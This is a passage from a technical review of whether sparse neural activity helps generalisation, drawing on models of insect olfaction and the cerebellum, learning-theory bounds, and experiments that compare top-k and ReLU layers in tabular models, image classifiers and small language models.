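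Density affects both. Two random patterns share a fraction of their active units equal to the density, but most pairs of real stimuli are somewhat alike. Suppose each unit adds up its inputs with random weights and becomes active when the sum exceeds a threshold, so that a higher threshold gives a sparser code. For two stimuli with a given correlation, the share of one stimulus's active units that the other also activates is:

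| Density | Unrelated (correlation 0) | Somewhat similar (0.5) | Very similar (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 86% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 69% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 54% |

At a density of 50%, the very similar pair shares only 1.3 times as many units as the somewhat similar pair. At 1% it shares 4.2 times as many, so a sparse code makes it easier to tell similar things apart. But the very similar pair also overlaps less as the code gets sparser, which is a problem if those two stimuli are noisy views of the same thing. In a layer of 1,000 units with ten active, about one time in nine the second view activates three or fewer of the ten units that the first view activated.

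### Where the best density falls

Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013), in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, studied this conflict in a model whose randomly connected units mix two sources of information, such as a stimulus and its context. A readout has to respond differently to similar combinations but consistently to noisy versions of the same combination. Lower density makes similar combinations easier to distinguish but makes responses to noisy versions less consistent. In all the realistic cases they analysed, performance was best when each unit responded to about 10% of inputs, an average density of about 0.1.

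The fruit fly's sense of smell comes close to this figure. An odour activates 5–10% of the Kenyon cells, the neurons in which a fly forms memories of odours. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* considers why the fly doesn't use one cell per odour. A fly has about 2,000 Kenyon cells, so such a code could represent only about 2,000 odours, and the fly would miss an odour whenever that odour's cell failed to respond. The fly also benefits from some overlap between the cells that respond to different odours, because natural odours are mixtures that vary from one encounter to the next.

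Locusts have a much sparser code than flies, with about 1% of Kenyon cells active. In a model of the locust olfactory system, *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* finds that the firing threshold sets a sharp boundary between generalising and discriminating. Locusts may manage with a smaller fraction of active cells because they have about 50,000 Kenyon cells, so 1% is still about 500 cells, more than a fly activates for any odour.

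The 10% optimum also depends on the connections being random and fixed. *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Reduces the Dimensionality of Sparsely Coded Representations* uses a similar model that keeps replacing some of its units, as the hippocampus replaces old neurons with newborn ones. The best code becomes sparser the longer this replacement continues.

### Smooth tasks favour denser codes

In Barak's model, new stimuli are noisy versions of old ones, so generalising means recognising an old stimulus despite the noise. Many tasks instead require a response to a stimulus that lies between the ones already learned. When someone reaches for a cup, for example, the right muscle command changes gradually with the position of the arm.

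Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues compared the two kinds of task in a model of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement (*Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*). The model expands a few task variables into a wide layer of ReLU units with random weights. A shared threshold sets the density, and only the readout is trained.

In the recognition task, the readout learned random labels for random stimuli, and Xie and colleagues tested it on noisy copies of those stimuli. The best density stayed below 0.1 regardless of the number of stimuli, the amount of noise, or the number of variables describing each stimulus. In the other task, the readout learned a function that varied continuously with the input. The best code was denser for functions that varied more slowly, and this effect was strongest with few training examples.

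Random labels explain much of the difference. If neighbouring stimuli have unrelated labels, anything the readout carries over from one to the other is an error. If the correct output changes slowly between neighbouring stimuli, this carry-over helps, and codes with more overlap produce more of it. Xie and colleagues suggest that different regions of the cerebellum may have different densities for this reason. This would also explain why several recent recordings found dense activity in the cerebellum's granule cells, where classical theories predicted sparse activity.

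*Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* reaches a similar conclusion for trained networks. When the target function was smooth, networks that learned sparse features generalised worse than methods that didn't learn features. "Sparse" here means that the trained network relies on few features overall, rather than that its activity ratio is low, so the result supports Xie and colleagues only indirectly. In neuroscience, *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* describes poorer generalisation as an especially serious drawback of sparse coding. It argues that silent synapses and inhibitory neurons can provide the fast learning and large memory that theorists had credited to sparseness alone.

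### A bound on the error

Learning theorists ask whether sparsity can guarantee that a network with few errors on its training data will also make few errors on new data. A network with thousands of units can memorise its training set. But if only a few units are active for each stimulus, the network behaves like a much smaller one.

Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, turned this idea into a bound for ReLU classifiers. It relies on units that are safely inactive, meaning that their inputs are far enough below zero for their outputs to stay at zero when all the weights change slightly. With K hidden layers and m training examples, the error rate on new data is, with high probability, at most the sum of three terms:

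- the share of training examples that the network gets wrong or gets right by too small a margin
- 2K times the share of training examples for which some layer has too few safely inactive units
- a term that grows with the distance between the trained weights and a reference network, and shrinks as 1/√m

The user chooses how many safely inactive units to require in each layer. Requiring more reduces the margin needed in the bound's first term and can shrink the last term, but it increases the middle term because more examples fail the requirement. The bound's main attraction is that it holds for any degree of sparsity and makes no strong assumptions about the data.

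The bound is informative only for very small networks. Muthukumar and Sulam tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using networks with one hidden layer of 100 to 1,000 units. For the 100-unit network, the bound was below 1 when the reference network had been trained on 5% of the data. It was close to 1 when all the reference weights were zero, which is useless because an error rate can never exceed 1.

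Sparsity may not have contributed much even in the successful case. The last term depends on an "effective width" that counts the inputs as well as the hidden units, and the calculation treats all 784 MNIST inputs as active. By their formula, having 90 of the 100 hidden units safely inactive lowers the effective width by only 7%. Having the same proportion inactive in a 1,000-unit layer would roughly halve it. They also found that wider networks used a smaller share of their connections, which helps explain why the bound didn't grow much with width.

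### When sparse networks are easier to learn

In *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations*, Awasthi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) asked whether functions computed by sparse networks are easier to learn. They considered networks with n inputs, each either 1 or −1, and one hidden layer of s ReLU units, of which at most k are active for any input.

Such networks can still compute useful functions. Suppose the input contains a three-digit binary address and eight data bits, and the network has to output the bit at that address. It can do this with one unit per address, at most one of which is active at a time. Unlike a network with dead units, this one needs all eight of its units.

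Awasthi and colleagues prove that, if all inputs are equally likely, an algorithm can learn these functions much faster than it could learn dense networks of the same size. The hard case for dense networks is parity, which depends on whether the number of −1s is odd or even. Flipping any one relevant input changes the answer, so finding only some of the relevant inputs doesn't help a learner predict it. A network with few active units can't be that sensitive to single flips on average, so simple combinations of a few inputs approximate it well. The algorithm fits those combinations by ordinary regression.

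The advantage depends on the inputs being equally likely. For some other distributions, learning is probably intractable even with one active unit. The guarantee is also uninformative at practical sizes. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 units, one of them active, the formula allows combinations of more than 46,000 inputs at a time, ignoring constant factors, so it includes every possible combination of the 768 inputs.

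Another result from Awasthi and colleagues holds for any distribution. For a network with n inputs and s hidden units, a learner needs at least about s² training examples without sparsity. If only k hidden units are active on each input, about k·s·n examples are enough, so sparsity helps when s is much larger than k·n. T5-Base does not meet this condition. It has 768 inputs, and about 83 of its 3,072 hidden units were active, so k·n is about 64,000, or 21 times s. Both results show that sparsity can help in principle, but neither explains why real language models generalise.

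### Sparse and dense layers on 121 tasks

The most direct test is to train sparse and dense layers on the same data. Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026) did this in *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*. Their network had one hidden layer, like the models of Barak and Xie, but training also adjusted the weights into that layer. They compared ReLU with a top-k rule that left at most 10% of the units active, using 73 classification and 48 regression problems from OpenML, a public collection of data sets. They tested eight layer widths, from the same width as the input to 256 times as wide.

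At widths of at least twice the input's, the sparse layer's median accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of the dense layer's, or within 0.83 after correction for testing eight widths. These margins come from equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a larger gap. This is stronger evidence of similar accuracy than failing to find a significant difference, which could result from having too few data sets.

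The exception was the narrowest layer, where the tests could rule out only gaps above 1.5 points. If the input has fewer than 20 numbers, 10% of a layer that wide is a single unit. In regression, top-k explained less of the variation than ReLU in narrow layers. The median gap was 4.4 percentage points when the layer was as wide as the input, and the gap was reliably within about 2 points only when the layer was at least 16 times as wide.

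In these comparisons, Asghari and colleagues chose the best k for each task on separate validation data, which gave top-k a setting to tune that ReLU lacks. They also ran the classification tasks with the density fixed. The median differences from ReLU, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

| Width relative to input | 10% active | 3% active | 1% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 0.00 | −0.59 | −2.42 |
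| 8× | −0.01 | −0.53 | −2.06 |
| 16× | 0.00 | −0.33 | −2.00 |
| 64× | −0.01 | −0.14 | −0.99 |
| 128× | 0.00 | −0.35 | −0.61 |
| 256× | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.35 |

Wider layers can therefore be sparser. To lose no more than one point of accuracy, layers up to 16 times as wide as the input need 10% of their units active, but 3% is enough in layers at least 64 times as wide, after correction for multiple tests. The wider layers still have slightly more active units, because 3% of a layer 64 times as wide as the input is 1.9 units per input number, while 10% of one 16 times as wide is 1.6. The experiment covered only three densities, though, so fewer active units could be enough.

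Sparse top-k codes did about as well as ReLU codes overall. With 10% of units active and a code four times as wide as the input, top-k did better than ReLU on 23 data sets, worse on 30 and about the same on 13.

Sparse layers also had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. In layers at least eight times as wide as the input, top-k scored a median of 0.7 to 1.6 points higher than ReLU on the training data but no better on the test data. If sparsity prevented overfitting, the gap should have been smaller.

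Sparse codes did do better in one comparison, where Asghari and colleagues let each unit output only 0 or 1. The sparse code lost almost no classification accuracy, while the dense code lost about 0.4 points in the widest layers, which left the sparse code 0.5 to 0.6 points ahead. With top-k, most of the information seems to be in which units are active, so their exact strengths matter less.

### An image classifier and a language model

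Asghari and colleagues then replaced ReLU with top-k in two deeper networks, an MLP-Mixer (an image classifier built from feed-forward blocks) and a small transformer trained on Wikipedia text. They trained each network from scratch with five random seeds and three widths.

With 10% of the units active, accuracy changed by an average of −0.04 points in the Mixer and perplexity by −0.1% in the transformer, both well within the variation between seeds. This was an easy test for the transformer because its ReLU blocks had become sparse by themselves, with 13%, 9% and 6% of their units active at the three widths. In the two wider versions, the top-k network was therefore denser than the ReLU one.

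Keeping only 3% active had a cost, which mostly shrank as the blocks became wider:

| Network | 4× width | 8× width | 16× width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer, accuracy | −3.46 points | −2.20 points | −1.77 points |
| Transformer with 128-number vectors, perplexity | +3.3% | +3.3% | +2.9% |
| Transformer with 256-number vectors, perplexity | +4.6% | +3.5% | +1.6% |
| Transformer with 512-number vectors, perplexity | +2.2% | +1.2% | −0.2% |

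Korznikov and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their small top-k language models, where extra width made up for a smaller k. In the largest transformer here, top-k with 10% of units active beat ReLU in 12 of 15 comparisons, but it lowered perplexity by only 0.3% to 0.5%. Replacing ReLU with GELU had larger effects than limiting activity to 10% of the units. It raised the Mixer's accuracy by 0.8 to 1.0 points but worsened the smallest transformer's perplexity by 2% to 6%. The largest of these models had 101 million parameters, so the results may not hold for models a thousand times larger.

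### Robustness to noise

In a sparse code, silent ReLU units block small amounts of noise. But when few units are active, each one matters more, and the signal they send is weaker.

*Synaptic Plasticity and Connectivity Requirements to Produce Stimulus-Pair Specific Responses* illustrates the second effect. It trained simulated networks of spiking neurons to recognise pairs of stimuli. In sparser networks, fewer cells were active but each was more selective, so the networks would score higher on a measure of lifetime sparseness. But their decisions were unreliable because the neurons reading the code received too little input to overcome random background activity. Stronger connections might have compensated for this.

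*How Can We Be So Dense?* (Ahmad and Scheinkman, 2019) found the opposite in artificial networks. It argues that sparse codes resist noise if the layer is wide enough, because noise is then very unlikely to turn one valid pattern into another. On handwritten digits and spoken commands, the sparse networks were about as accurate as dense ones on clean data and considerably more accurate on noisy data. But they had sparse weights as well as sparse activations, and a unit with fewer connections picks up noise from fewer inputs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the sparse activations.

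These findings fit the calculation at the start of the section. At a density of 1%, a noisy view changed nearly half of the active units, but it shared over fifty times as many active units with the original as an unrelated stimulus did. A wide layer has enough active units for a readout to detect that difference in overlap reliably, but a narrow one may not.

### Forgetting between tasks

A network that learns one task and then another often forgets the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1991) attributes this to overlap between the tasks' representations. If both tasks use the same units, training on the second changes weights that the first depends on.

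To reduce forgetting, French sharpened the hidden layer's activity during training. For each stimulus, the algorithm slightly raised the activations of the most active units and lowered the rest, then adjusted the incoming weights to make that pattern more likely next time. The codes became sparser and overlapped less, and the network forgot less. He called these codes "semi-distributed" because they lie between local and fully distributed codes.

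ReLU and top-k offer similar protection, since under plain gradient descent a stimulus doesn't change the weights of units that are inactive for it. But a task consists of many stimuli. If each one activates a random 1% of the units, 500 stimuli together activate more than 99% of the layer. Low density therefore protects an old task only if the new task mostly uses different units, and you can't tell whether it does from the number of active units per stimulus.

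Experiments have given mixed results. *Compete to Compute* (Srivastava et al., 2013) divided units into small groups in which only the most active unit kept its activation, and reported that this avoided catastrophic forgetting. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow et al., 2013) compared this rule with other activation functions and found that their ranking changed from one pair of tasks to another. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, helped consistently. The groups contained two units each, so half of the units were active, and the comparison provides little evidence about densities of a few per cent.

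In *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, Bricken and colleagues (2023) tested a much sparser network that combined a top-k rule with several other changes inspired by the brain. The network learned a series of tasks well without storing old examples or being told which task it was doing. They removed the changes one at a time and found that every one was necessary. Top-k alone was not enough, as one would expect if low density doesn't by itself assign different units to different tasks.

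### Cause and correlation

A correlation between sparsity and better generalisation across a large collection of models would not show that sparsity is the cause. Larger models in the same family tend to be both sparser and more accurate, so model size could produce the correlation.

The flatness of the loss may be another common cause. The equation by Peng and colleagues connects it to the number of active units. They cite evidence that flat minima often generalise better, and note a link between flatness and robustness to disturbed inputs. Noisy training could therefore lead a network to a flat minimum, which might in turn produce sparsity, robustness and good generalisation.

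Sparsity could also cause flatness. If a unit is inactive by a clear margin, slightly changing its incoming weights does not change the output, so each such unit makes the loss flatter in some directions. This is essentially how sparsity enters Muthukumar and Sulam's bound.

Flatness is an uncertain explanation because it depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying the first matrix of a ReLU block by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves every output unchanged, since ReLU(10z) = 10 · ReLU(z). The same units are active and the network generalises equally well, but the curvature of the loss with respect to the second matrix is 100 times as large. A measure of flatness has to account for this rescaling before it can explain either sparsity or generalisation.

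Experiments that change sparsity directly are better evidence than correlations. Asghari and colleagues imposed a density of 10% and found almost no change in test accuracy. Sakana AI and NVIDIA used an L1 penalty to cut the number of active units 31-fold. Accuracy on reasoning tasks stayed about the same, and the prediction loss rose slightly. Peng and colleagues made changes to increase sparsity, which slightly improved a language model's loss but slightly lowered an image classifier's accuracy. If low density itself improved generalisation much, at least one of these experiments should have shown a clear gain.
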